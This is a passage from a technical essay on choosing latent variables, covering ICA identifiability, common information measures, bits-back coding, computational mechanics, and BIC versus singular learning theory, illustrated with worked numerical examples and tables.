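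Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on intelligence, usually makes both assumptions. It treats a set of test scores $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted mixture of factors $\mathbf{s}$ plus separate noise for each test, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$. Suppose the factors are verbal and spatial ability, and that they are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If we replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the new factors are also independent and normal with the same variance, and adjusting the weights in $\mathbf{A}$ gives exactly the same distribution of scores. Any rotation of the factors works too, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change.

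The scores are independent given either pair of factors, and each pair is a function of the other, so the pairs carry the same latent information by the isomorphism standard. But "verbal ability" and "verbal plus spatial ability" are different concepts, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. The scrambled-labels problem also arises here, in a model that assumes independence twice.

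Rotation stops being harmless once the factors aren't normally distributed. Suppose each is +1 or −1 with equal chances. If their sum is zero then their difference can't be, and if their sum isn't zero then their difference must be. The rotated factors are uncorrelated but clearly dependent, so an analyst who insists on independence can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof that it works when there is no noise and there are as many observables as components:

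1. After rescaling, we can assume that $\mathbf{A}$ is a rotation, possibly with reflections. If the mixtures $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}$ are also independent of one another, their log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are all zero.
2. It follows that $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{D}\mathbf{A}^\top$ is diagonal, where $\mathbf{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of the components' log densities.
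3. For normal components with equal variance, $\mathbf{D}$ is a constant times the identity, so every rotation satisfies the condition.
4. For other components, the entries of $\mathbf{D}$ vary, and we can pick a point where they all differ. Then $\mathbf{A}$ can only reorder the components and flip their signs.

The order and scale of the components remain arbitrary, which rarely matters.

### Nonlinear mixtures

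The proof depends on the mixing being linear. If the observables can be any smooth, invertible function of the latents, independence no longer picks out the components, whatever their distributions. Georges Darmois gave the construction behind this result in the 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended it in 1999. If the observables are height and weight, for example, the first latent can be height and the second can be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniform at every height, so the two latents are independent, and together they determine both observables. But pairing weight with height percentile among people of the same weight works equally well. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that this leads to the absurd conclusion that any observed variable could count as an independent component.

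Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is the attempt to learn latents that each match one factor of variation, such as an object's color. Any set of two or more independent continuous latents can be mixed in infinitely many invertible ways that make every new latent depend on every old one but keep the latents' joint distribution the same. A learner that sees only the observables therefore can't tell the original latents from the mixed ones.

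They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. Several of the methods penalize the total correlation of the latents directly. Most of them made the sampled latents less dependent, but the average values that researchers normally use as the representation often became more dependent. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The theorem implies that independence alone can't be what makes a method succeed. It doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit.

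Recent work avoids the impossibility results by using data from several conditions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes we also observe an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The latents are independent given each value of this variable, but their distributions change with it. A false set of latents then passes the test only if it is independent in every condition. Weight percentiles calculated in one country, for example, needn't be independent of height in another. If the distributions belong to certain standard families and vary enough, Khemakhem and colleagues can recover the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

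The proofs compare log densities across conditions. The unknown map from latents to observables contributes the same term in every condition, so subtracting one log density from another removes that term and leaves only the change in the latents' log density. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Modulation Models* that many identifiability results rest on this comparison. They also work out a case where the conditions vary too little, so the data determine the latents only along the directions in which the conditions differ. Along other directions, the latents can be almost anything.

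Interventions can play the same role when the latents cause one another and so aren't independent. A "hard" intervention cuts a latent off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that researchers can recover the causal graph, and the latents up to order and scale, if the map to the observables is linear and every latent has a hard intervention. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that weaker interventions may leave each latent mixed with its parents.

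Requiring one intervention per latent is demanding, but Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that a logarithmic number can be enough if each intervention may change several latents at once, even when it is unknown which latents each one changes. All these methods still need assumptions about what stays fixed, because changes across environments identify a representation only if the model restricts which mechanisms, and which parts of the measurement process, may change (*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, 2026).

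### Who chose the observables?

Conditional independence avoids the choice of a coding language, but it depends on how someone first divided the world into variables. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent bits, each 1 with probability 1/4. Another observer records $A$ and $C = A \text{ xor } B$, which is 1 when $A$ and $B$ differ. Both observers have exactly the same information, since $B = A \text{ xor } C$. But $C$ is 1 with probability 1/4 when $A$ is 0 and 3/4 when $A$ is 1. The first observer has nothing for a latent to explain, and the second has a dependence of 0.143 bits. (If $B$ were a fair bit, $A$ and $C$ would be independent, so the example needs a biased one.)

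The trick also works in reverse. We can keep the noisy copy $X_1$ and replace the other copy, $X_2$, with a bit that records whether the two disagree. They disagree with probability 0.18 whatever the value of $X_1$, so the new variables are independent and we no longer have any reason to posit $Z$.

| Variables | Sum of separate entropies, in bits | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
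| $A$ and $B$ | 1.623 | 1.623 | 0 |
| $A$ and $A \text{ xor } B$ | 1.766 | 1.623 | 0.143 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 2 | 1.680 | 0.320 |
| $X_1$ and $X_1 \text{ xor } X_2$ | 1.680 | 1.680 | 0 |

This resembles the "grue" problem, although the dependence on language is narrower. Rewriting each observable separately, such as by changing its units or renaming its values, preserves every independence. The independences can change only when someone combines several observables into one.

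A defender of the criterion can reply that we have to agree on some observables before we can ask what explains them. People who disagree about latents can often do this easily. Two doctors with rival theories of an illness can agree that temperature is one measurement and coughing another. The disagreement bit also differs in practice from the two copies, because nobody can record it without reading both.

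But this is hard to turn into a general rule. Suppose a dart lands at random on a board, and one region of the board lies inside another. Hitting the inner region is correlated with hitting the outer one, and if the throw is truly random, no earlier event screens them off. The natural response is that the two events overlap and so aren't distinct enough to need a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "overlap" just means having outcomes in common, this would exempt every correlated pair from needing a common cause, because we can draw any two correlated events as overlapping regions of possible outcomes. The agreement on observables therefore has to come from knowledge of how people made the measurements, which the joint distribution doesn't contain.

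## Does the shortest code make the observations independent?

Once we agree on the observables $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$, we can apply both criteria to the same latent $\Lambda$ and compare the results. Suppose the sender and receiver already know every probability, so the message needn't describe a model. An **explicit code**, which encodes the latent and then each observable given the latent, has an expected length of $H(\Lambda) + \sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda)$. The **code excess** is that length minus the least possible, which is the joint entropy $H(X)$.

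### Where the extra bits come from

We can split the code excess into two parts using only the definitions of entropy and total correlation.

1. By the definition of total correlation given the latent, $\sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) = H(X \mid \Lambda) + TC(X \mid \Lambda)$.
2. Adding $H(\Lambda)$ gives the length of the explicit code. Since $H(\Lambda) + H(X \mid \Lambda) = H(\Lambda, X)$, that length is $H(\Lambda, X) + TC(X \mid \Lambda)$.
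3. We can also write the joint entropy the other way round, as $H(\Lambda, X) = H(X) + H(\Lambda \mid X)$.
4. Subtracting $H(X)$ leaves

$$H(\Lambda) + \sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X) = TC(X \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda \mid X).$$

The first term on the right is the unexplained dependence, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the latent. The topic example shows how each can arise.

| Latent for the three tokens | Explicit code, in bits | Unexplained dependence | Uncertainty about the latent | Code excess |
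|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Topic and an unrelated coin flip | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First token | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three tokens | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither part can be negative, so if the excess is zero, the observables are independent given the latent, and they determine its value. This also holds approximately. For example, if the excess is 0.01 bits, the unexplained dependence is at most 0.01 bits.

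The converse fails because a latent can mediate perfectly and still make the message longer than necessary, as the coin flip shows. Zero excess also doesn't pick out a concept. Ann's topic and Ben's first token both have zero excess, and so does a copy of all the data, which is the latent Suppes and Zanotti used in their proof. A copy has zero excess for any dataset, so a sender who may use any latent can always reach the minimum without finding a concept.

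If we limit the number of values the latent can have so that it can't simply copy the observables, the shortest code may no longer make them independent. Suppose the observables are three noisy copies of a fair bit $Z$, each wrong with probability 0.1. By Kruskal's theorem, $Z$ is the only two-valued latent that makes them conditionally independent, apart from renaming its values. Its code excess is 0.138 bits, because the three copies don't fully determine $Z$. They do determine their majority vote, so the only excess for the vote is the dependence that remains between the copies given the vote, which is 0.040 bits. The vote therefore gives a shorter code than $Z$, even though it doesn't make the copies independent.

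Sometimes a code with no latent is even shorter. With two copies, stating $Z$ saves bits only if each copy is wrong less than about 11% of the time. Above that rate, the copies are still independent given $Z$, but the code that states $Z$ is longer than one that ignores the dependence between them.

### Getting the extra bits back

A sender can use **bits-back coding** to recover the part of the excess that comes from uncertainty about the latent. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the method to work by Chris Wallace in 1990 and by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993. The sender must also have other data to transmit, such as a compressed file whose bits look like fair coin flips.

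Suppose the two noisy copies are 0 and 1. Since they disagree, $Z$ is equally likely to be either value.

1. The sender takes the next bit of the file and uses it as the value of $Z$.
2. The sender transmits $Z$, which takes 1 bit, and then the copies given $Z$. One copy is right, which takes 0.152 bits, and the other is wrong, which takes 3.322. The total is 4.474 bits.
3. The receiver decodes $Z$ and the copies, sees that the copies disagree, and so knows that $Z$ came from the file. The receiver now has that bit of the file, and the sender doesn't need to transmit it again.

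The net cost is 3.474 bits, which is $-\log_2 0.09$, the ideal code length for an outcome with probability 0.09. In general, Bayes' theorem gives

$$-\log_2 P(\lambda) - \log_2 P(x \mid \lambda) + \log_2 P(\lambda \mid x) = -\log_2 P(x).$$

The receiver recovers an average of $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ bits, or 0.258 bits for $Z$. If the sender picks the latent from its true distribution given the observables, unexplained dependence still adds the full $TC(X \mid \Lambda)$ to the code length.

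In realistic models nobody can compute $P(\lambda \mid x)$ exactly, so the sender uses an approximation $q$, which lengthens the code by the divergence $D(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x))$. The code length is then minus the "evidence lower bound", which researchers already maximize when they train variational autoencoders, a common type of neural network with latents. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, used such a network to compress images of handwritten digits. For black-and-white images, they achieved the predicted 0.19 bits per pixel, compared with 0.25 for the general-purpose program bz2. For grayscale images, they achieved 1.41 bits per pixel against a prediction of 1.39.

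They chained the images together, using the compressed bits of each image as the "file" for the next. Starting the chain took about 400 extra bits. Someone who transmits a single image and nothing else saves no bits this way, so the latent adds its full code length to the message. The method also works for continuous latents, which would take infinitely many bits to state exactly. Each extra digit of precision adds bits to the latent's description, but the receiver recovers the same number of additional bits of the "file".

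If the aim is just to compress data, uncertainty about the latent probably shouldn't count against it, because the sender can use the choice of the latent's value to transmit bits from an unrelated file. After subtracting those bits, the code length is exactly $H(X)$ for every latent that mediates, so code length can't distinguish between them. But $Z$ is an odd summary of the data. When the copies disagree, the value that the receiver decodes for $Z$ comes from the unrelated file, and it tells the receiver nothing about the copies that they don't already show.

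### How small can a mediator be?

If a latent mediates, its code excess is $H(\Lambda \mid X) = H(\Lambda) - I(X;\Lambda)$. The shortest explicit code minimizes this difference. Information theorists have instead minimized $I(X;\Lambda)$ or $H(\Lambda)$, which rules out large copies of the data.

They start with a problem about generating data. Two people in separate rooms must each produce one observable, so that the two observables have a given joint distribution. Both people receive the same random message, and each can also flip private coins. The message is a latent that mediates, because the two people act independently once it is fixed. The problem is to find how long the message has to be.

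**Wyner's common information** is the answer Aaron Wyner gave in 1975 for people who produce long runs of pairs and need to match the distribution only approximately:

$$C_W = \min_{\Lambda \text{ mediates}} I(X;\Lambda).$$

This measure doesn't count information in the latent that is unrelated to the observables. For example, if we add an unrelated coin flip to the topic, the measure stays at 1 bit.

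**Exact common information** applies when the distribution has to be exactly right. Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014), in *Exact Common Information*, showed that for a single pair, the shortest message has an expected length within 1 bit of

$$G = \min_{\Lambda \text{ mediates}} H(\Lambda),$$

which they call the common entropy. An unrelated coin flip does count here.

**Gács-Körner common information**, from 1973, reverses the problem. Each person now sees one observable, and they have to name the same value without communicating. The common information is the largest entropy this value can have. To find it, we draw a line between each pair of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that can occur together. As *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) explains, the best value to name is the connected piece of the diagram that contains the observed pair. For two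 tokens in the topic example, one piece contains "cat" and "dog" and the other contains "hammer" and "saw", so the shared value is the topic, though in general the shared value needn't mediate.

For two observables, these measures always come in the same order:

$$C_{GK} \le I(X_1;X_2) \le C_W \le G.$$

The shared value is a function of both observables, so its entropy can't exceed their mutual information. A latent that mediates between the observables must contain all of the information that one gives about the other, so $I(X;\Lambda)$ is at least their mutual information. $I(X;\Lambda)$ also can't exceed $H(\Lambda)$.

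If $S$ is the shared value, then $I(X_1;X_2) = H(S) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid S)$, so the first two measures are equal exactly when $S$ mediates. In that case $S$ is one of the latents in the two minimizations, and all four measures are equal. With two tokens, each measure is 1 bit. Two observables also have an exact natural latent exactly when $S$ mediates. A natural latent is Wentworth and Lorell's term for a latent that mediates and that we can work out from any single observable.

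The topic is the smallest mediator in this example because every latent that mediates must determine the topic. If some value of a mediating latent left both topics possible, the first token could be "cat" while the second was "hammer", but that pair never occurs. Minimizing entropy among the mediators leaves only the topic itself, so it selects Ann's latent over Ben's, which the code excess couldn't do.

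*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's measure to more than two observables. For three tokens, his measure is still 1 bit, but their total correlation is 2 bits, so total correlation can't simply replace mutual information in the chain.

### Three latents for the noisy copies

For two noisy copies, the measures are no longer equal, and each way of judging a mediator favors a different latent.

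The generator $Z$ minimizes $I(X;\Lambda)$. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives Wyner's formula for a pair of fair bits that differ with probability $a_0$. Here $a_0$ is 0.18, and the formula gives 0.742 bits, which equals the information the copies provide about $Z$.

The latent with the least entropy is less intuitive. A formula by Kumar and colleagues for two yes-or-no observables gives a latent with two values. With probability 0.390, it takes a value that makes both copies 0. Otherwise, each copy is independently 1 with probability 0.82. This gives the same distribution as before, since both copies are 0 with probability $0.390 + 0.610 \times 0.18^2 = 0.41$ and both are 1 with probability $0.610 \times 0.82^2 = 0.41$. Its entropy is 0.965 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of $Z$, because its values aren't equally likely.

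The third latent is a copy of $X_1$. Given this latent, encoding $X_1$ takes no additional bits and encoding $X_2$ takes 0.680 bits, so its explicit code has the minimum length.

| Latent | Entropy $H(\Lambda)$, in bits | Information about the copies $I(X;\Lambda)$ | Code excess | Explicit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator $Z$ | 1 | **0.742** | 0.258 | 1.938 |
| Lopsided latent | **0.965** | 0.851 | 0.114 | 1.794 |
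| Copy of $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1.680** |
| Copy of both | 1.680 | 1.680 | **0** | **1.680** |

All four latents mediate perfectly. The bold figures are the lowest in each column. Some of these minima aren't unique, because a copy of $X_2$ does as well as a copy of $X_1$, and a mirror image of the lopsided latent, which forces both copies to be 1, has the same entropy as the original. So even someone who has settled on a single measure may have to choose between latents that aren't functions of each other.

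Wyner's measure favors $Z$, which did generate the data in this example. But it would also have favored $Z$ if the lopsided latent had generated the data, because both latents can produce exactly the same distribution. When there are too few copies to identify their source, preferring small latents doesn't identify it either.

The Gács-Körner information of the copies is zero. Every combination of values can occur, so the diagram has only one connected piece and the two people can't agree on anything informative. If the copies were perfect, this measure would be 1 bit, but even an error rate of one in a thousand reduces it to zero, while Wyner's measure falls only to 0.998 bits.

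The difference between these two measures also appears in a coding problem that Robert Gray and Wyner studied. Two receivers get a common message, and each also gets a private message and has to recover one observable. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) describes Wyner's measure as the shortest common message that keeps the total length of the three messages at $H(X)$. With long runs of noisy copies, the common message takes 0.742 bits per pair and each private one takes 0.469, for a total of 1.680. This also avoids the code excess of $Z$. But each receiver reads 1.211 bits to recover an observable with 1 bit of entropy. The Gács-Körner measure is the longest common message that lets each receiver read no more than the entropy of its own observable.

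### Long runs and exactness

The common entropy of 0.965 bits is for a single pair of copies. People who produce many pairs can sometimes share fewer bits per pair by using one latent for all of them. Kumar and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no observables, in which three of the four combinations are equally likely and the fourth never occurs. One pair requires a latent with 0.918 bits of entropy, so two pairs with separate latents require 1.837 bits. A single latent for both pairs requires at most 1.753 bits.

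They asked whether the number of bits per pair eventually falls to Wyner's measure, as it does in some cases. Yu and Tan proved in *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (2018) that it does not for noisy copies. With an error rate of 0.1, exact generation takes 0.786 bits per pair however long the run, compared with 0.742 for approximate generation. Because the two people act independently once they have the message, they occasionally produce runs with an unusual number of disagreements. Exact generation needs a longer message because the probabilities of these rare runs must also be right, whereas errors in them don't matter for approximate generation.

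Yu and Tan also gave a condition under which exactness requires no extra bits. There must be a latent that attains Wyner's minimum and has the following property. For each value of the latent, if we restrict the original joint distribution to the combinations of observables that can occur with that value, the observables are independent. The topic meets this condition, because the two tokens are independent once we restrict to pairs of animal words. $Z$ doesn't meet it, because each value of $Z$ allows all four combinations, and the copies are dependent across all four.

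In September 2026, Yu's *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Discrete Sources* proved a formula for the exact rate per pair for any two observables with finitely many values. It minimizes over latents for a single pair, whereas earlier formulas took a limit over longer and longer runs. The formula equals an upper bound that Yu and Tan had already found, so their condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

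### Searching for the smallest mediator

These minimizations are hard to carry out for observables with many values. In *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2020), Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues present an algorithm, LatentSearch, that looks for a latent with a low value of

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + \beta H(\Lambda).$$

The first term is the unexplained dependence, which also appears in the code excess. The second penalizes the latent's whole entropy, including the part that the observables determine, so a latent that copies the data is now penalized too. The weight $\beta$ sets how much unexplained dependence the user will accept to get a smaller latent.

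The algorithm starts with random probabilities for the latent's value given each pair of observations. At each step it computes the latent's distribution given $X_1$ alone, given $X_2$ alone, and overall. The new probability of each value $\lambda$ is proportional to

$$\frac{q(\lambda \mid x_1)\, q(\lambda \mid x_2)}{q(\lambda)^{1-\beta}}.$$

The user repeats this for many values of $\beta$ and keeps the latent with the least entropy among those that leave almost no dependence. The search can get stuck at a latent that isn't the best. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that it converges when $\beta = 1$, but a constant latent is then always optimal, because explaining one bit of dependence requires at least one bit of entropy. Useful searches need a smaller $\beta$, where they observed convergence only in experiments.

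Their main application is deciding whether two correlated variables have a hidden common cause or whether one affects the other directly. They assume that hidden common causes are simple and that hidden intermediate steps between a cause and its effect are not. If a simple latent makes the variables conditionally independent, they therefore conclude that it is a common cause. They prove a version of this in which "simple" means having few values. If one variable affects the other directly and the probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability 1 no latent with fewer values than either variable makes them conditionally independent. When "simple" means having low entropy, the general result is still a conjecture.

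An earlier version of the work, *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (2018), tested the entropy criterion on simulated variables with 20 values each. When the true latent also had 20 values, the method was nearly always right as long as the latent's entropy was below about 3.5 bits. The paper also tested the method on records of 45,222 people, with attributes such as education and occupation. When the cutoff for a simple latent was 80% of the smaller of the two variables' entropies, the resulting graph differed by only one edge from the one a standard method produced. With a cutoff of 100%, the method removed every edge. The result therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, which reflects how simple we expect hidden causes to be and isn't determined by the data.

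### Predicting a process and generating it

The same choice between latents arises for processes that unfold over time. **Computational mechanics** studies what an observer of such a process has to remember about its past. The two observables are the entire past and the entire future, and the latent is a model's present state. The past and future must be independent given that state.

A natural way to build a latent for prediction is to group pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups are the process's **causal states**. The past determines the current state, and the states retain everything about the past that helps with prediction. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) notes that the causal states give the smallest model, in both number of states and entropy, among models whose current state and next symbol always determine the next state.

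A model that only has to generate sequences with the right statistics can be smaller. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) worked out the smallest generators for sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. If each symbol differs from the previous one with probability 0.18, two neighboring symbols have the same joint distribution as our noisy copies. The causal state is then a copy of the last symbol, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the smallest generator uses the lopsided latent, which has an entropy of 0.965 bits. The direction of time also breaks the tie between the two copies, because predicting the future requires a copy of the earlier symbol and reconstructing the past requires a copy of the later one.

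The gap in memory between the causal states and the smallest generator grows as the sequence becomes more random. If each symbol differs from the last with probability 0.49, the past barely helps predict the future. The causal states still need 1 bit, because the two possible last symbols give slightly different predictions, while the smallest generator needs only 0.139 bits. At exactly 0.5, neither needs any memory.

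A generator can have more states than the predictive model and still have lower entropy. An earlier generator by Wolfgang Löhr has three states, but when the probability of a change is 0.4, its entropy is 0.922 bits, less than the 1 bit of the two causal states. The generator with the lowest entropy has two states and 0.650 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues point out that this matters for choosing models. A penalty on entropy will never favor the predictive model over a generator with lower entropy, but a penalty on the number of states might.

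*Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) objects that this comparison leaves out the extra information needed to specify the states. The symbols don't determine the states of the smaller generator, so specifying the sequence of states takes more information than specifying the symbols alone. In our example, the difference is 0.114 bits per symbol, which is the code excess of the lopsided latent. The causal states require no extra information, because the symbols determine them.

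## Where does Bayesian model selection stand between the two?

The code excess compares latents when the sender and receiver already know every probability. With real data they have to learn the probabilities too, and a Bayesian handles this by averaging over them. The **marginal likelihood** of a model $M$ with parameters $\theta$ and prior density $w$ is

$$P(x \mid M) = \int P(x \mid \theta)\, w(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

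where $P(x \mid \theta)$ already sums over every value of any latent in the model. Bayesian model selection multiplies this by the model's own prior probability and prefers the model with the highest product. A model's marginal likelihoods for all possible datasets add up to 1, so $-\log_2 P(x \mid M)$ is the length of a code for the data.

One of the earlier codes for coin flips, the prequential code that adds 1/2 to the count of heads, is also a marginal likelihood. Grünwald and Roos point out that it gives exactly the same probabilities as averaging over the coin's bias with **Jeffreys prior**. This prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters change. It therefore spreads its probability evenly over distributions that we can distinguish using data.

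For the number of heads in ten flips, *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) works out that the NML code takes 4.13 bits if there are three heads. We can compare that with two marginal likelihoods:

| Code length in bits | Three heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|
| NML | 4.13 | 2.22 |
| Marginal likelihood, Jeffreys prior | 3.93 | 2.50 |
| Marginal likelihood, uniform prior | 3.46 | 3.46 |

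The uniform prior makes all eleven counts equally likely, so it does better than NML on ordinary results and worse on extreme ones.

### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

The integral is often hard to compute. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz found an approximation, now called the **Bayesian information criterion** (BIC), that needs only the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$. The argument in outline is:

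1. With plenty of data, the likelihood is negligible except near $\hat\theta$.
2. Near $\hat\theta$ the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, so the likelihood has the shape of a Gaussian bump, and a smooth prior is roughly constant across it.
3. The width of the bump shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction. With $d$ parameters, its volume shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$.

Taking minus the logarithm gives

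$$-\log_2 P(x \mid M) \approx -\log_2 P(x \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n.$$

The two-part code gives the same formula when its parameters are rounded to steps of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so Bayesian model selection and description length agree to leading order.

The NML and marginal-likelihood code lengths can differ in the terms that don't grow with $n$. Write $|I(\theta)|$ for the determinant of the Fisher information and $w$ for the prior density. On top of the terms they share, NML adds $\log_2 \int \sqrt{|I(\theta)|}\,d\theta$, and the marginal likelihood adds $\log_2 \big(\sqrt{|I(\hat\theta)|}/w(\hat\theta)\big)$. If $w$ is Jeffreys prior, these two terms are equal, and the difference between the code lengths vanishes as the sample grows. With any other prior, a gap remains. If the prior density at $\hat\theta$ is a thousandth of what Jeffreys prior would give, the marginal-likelihood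 code is about 10 bits longer than the NML code, however large the sample.

The Jeffreys prior can't be normalized for Poisson and geometric models, so *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* uses the first observation to turn it into a proper prior for the remaining observations. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) shows that the match with NML fails for models with local constraints, where separate parts of the data have their own parameters, and that the choice of prior matters more there.

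BIC can at least choose between Ann's topic and Ben's first token, which both have zero code excess. If all the probabilities are unknown, Ann's two-class model has 19 parameters and Ben's four-class model has 39. Both fit the tokens equally well, so BIC favors Ann's model by $10 \log_2 n$ bits.

### When parameters become redundant

That figure is too large, because step 2 of the derivation fails for models with latents. Suppose we fit two classes to data that really come from one. The classes' relative sizes don't affect the fit if the classes are identical, and a class's other parameters don't affect it if the class is empty. The best-fitting parameter values therefore form connected lines or surfaces in parameter space, and the likelihood around them isn't a Gaussian bump. Statisticians call such a model **singular**, meaning that its Fisher information matrix has no inverse at some parameter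 values. All the classical latent variable models are singular, according to Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*.

The replacement for $d/2$ comes from the volume of parameter space in which the model's distribution is within a divergence $\epsilon$ of the truth. In an ordinary model each parameter has to be within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of its true value, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. A sample of size $n$ can't resolve divergences much below $1/n$, and the negative log of the volume at $\epsilon = 1/n$ is BIC's penalty, $(d/2)\log n$, up to a constant.

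A mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 has three parameters (two means and a weight). When the data come from a single standard normal, the weighted average of the two means must be within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of zero. The distance $\delta$ between the means changes the mixture's spread by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$ and otherwise affects only finer details, so $\delta$ can be as large as about $\epsilon^{1/4}$. The weight can be almost anything. The volume is therefore proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2} \times \epsilon^{1/4} = \epsilon^{3/4}$, and the penalty is $\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 n$ instead of $\tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 n$. For 100 observations, that is 5 bits instead of 10.

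Sumio Watanabe proved the general result. The penalty is

$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

where $\lambda$ is the **learning coefficient** and $m$, a whole number, is its multiplicity. With a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, $\lambda$ is never more than $d/2$. Drton and Plummer checked the normal mixture by simulation, with 200 samples at each of six sizes from 50 to 100. When the data came from two well-separated normals, the penalty grew as $1.49 \log n$, close to BIC's $1.5 \log n$. When they came from one, it grew as $0.81 \log n$, close to Watanabe's $0.75 \log n$.

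Using this result directly is circular, because the learning coefficient of a four-class model depends on the true number of classes, which is what we want to find out. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (**sBIC**) addresses this by computing, for each number of classes up to four, the score the four-class model would get if that number were the true one. It then averages these scores, weighting each by the marginal likelihood of the model with that number of classes. These marginal likelihoods have to be estimated in the same way, so the calculation starts from the smallest model and solves a quadratic equation for each larger one.

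They tested sBIC on 100 simulated samples, each with 100 people from four equally large classes answering eight yes-or-no questions. Exact learning coefficients weren't available, so they used upper bounds. These bounds depend on the prior over class sizes, which is set by $\phi$. A larger $\phi$ makes nearly empty classes less probable.

| Criterion | Penalty per superfluous class | Too few classes | Four classes | Too many |
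|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | $4.5 \log n$ | 47 | 53 | 0 |
| sBIC, $\phi = 5$ | $2.5 \log n$ | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| sBIC, $\phi = 4$ | $2 \log n$ | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| sBIC, $\phi = 3$ | $1.5 \log n$ | 0 | 62 | 38 |

With $\phi = 1$, which makes all combinations of class sizes equally probable, sBIC almost always chose six classes, the maximum allowed. A prior that allows nearly empty classes leaves a large volume of parameters that fit well, so the penalty for an extra class is small. In ordinary models the prior affects only a constant term, but here it changes the coefficient of $\log n$. Anyone who uses the marginal likelihood to count concepts therefore has to decide carefully how small a concept can be.

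Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, show that description length needs the same correction. They construct a two-part code that gives a distribution a shorter codeword if it takes up more of the parameter space. When the true distribution is in the model, the code's overhead is $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term, the same as for the marginal likelihood. So the two approaches still agree to leading order, provided that the code doesn't use bits to distinguish between parameters when the difference has no effect on the data.

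Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ for large neural networks, so researchers estimate a local version from the region around the trained parameters. Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with larger estimates were harder to compress. Researchers are still working out exact values for much smaller cases, as in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026).

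### Does it matter which class an item belongs to?

Even with these corrections, the marginal likelihood sums out the latent, so it omits one of the two parts of the code excess, the uncertainty about the latent. It does include something like the other part, the unexplained dependence, because a model that wrongly assumes independence within classes will fit the observables badly. This misfit is at most the unexplained dependence and can be less. Bayesian model selection is therefore closer to the conditional-independence criterion in how it treats latents than its usual grouping suggests.

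Biernacki, Celeux and Govaert (2000), in *Assessing a mixture model for clustering with the integrated completed likelihood*, proposed a criterion that does count the uncertainty about the latent. The **integrated completed likelihood** (ICL) scores the data together with the class labels. In the version that most people use, its length is

$$-\log_2 P(x \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + \sum_i H(\Lambda_i \mid x_i),$$

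where the last term adds up the uncertainty about each item's class. ICL is therefore the length of an explicit code plus the usual cost of the parameters. BIC is the length that remains if the sender uses bits-back coding.

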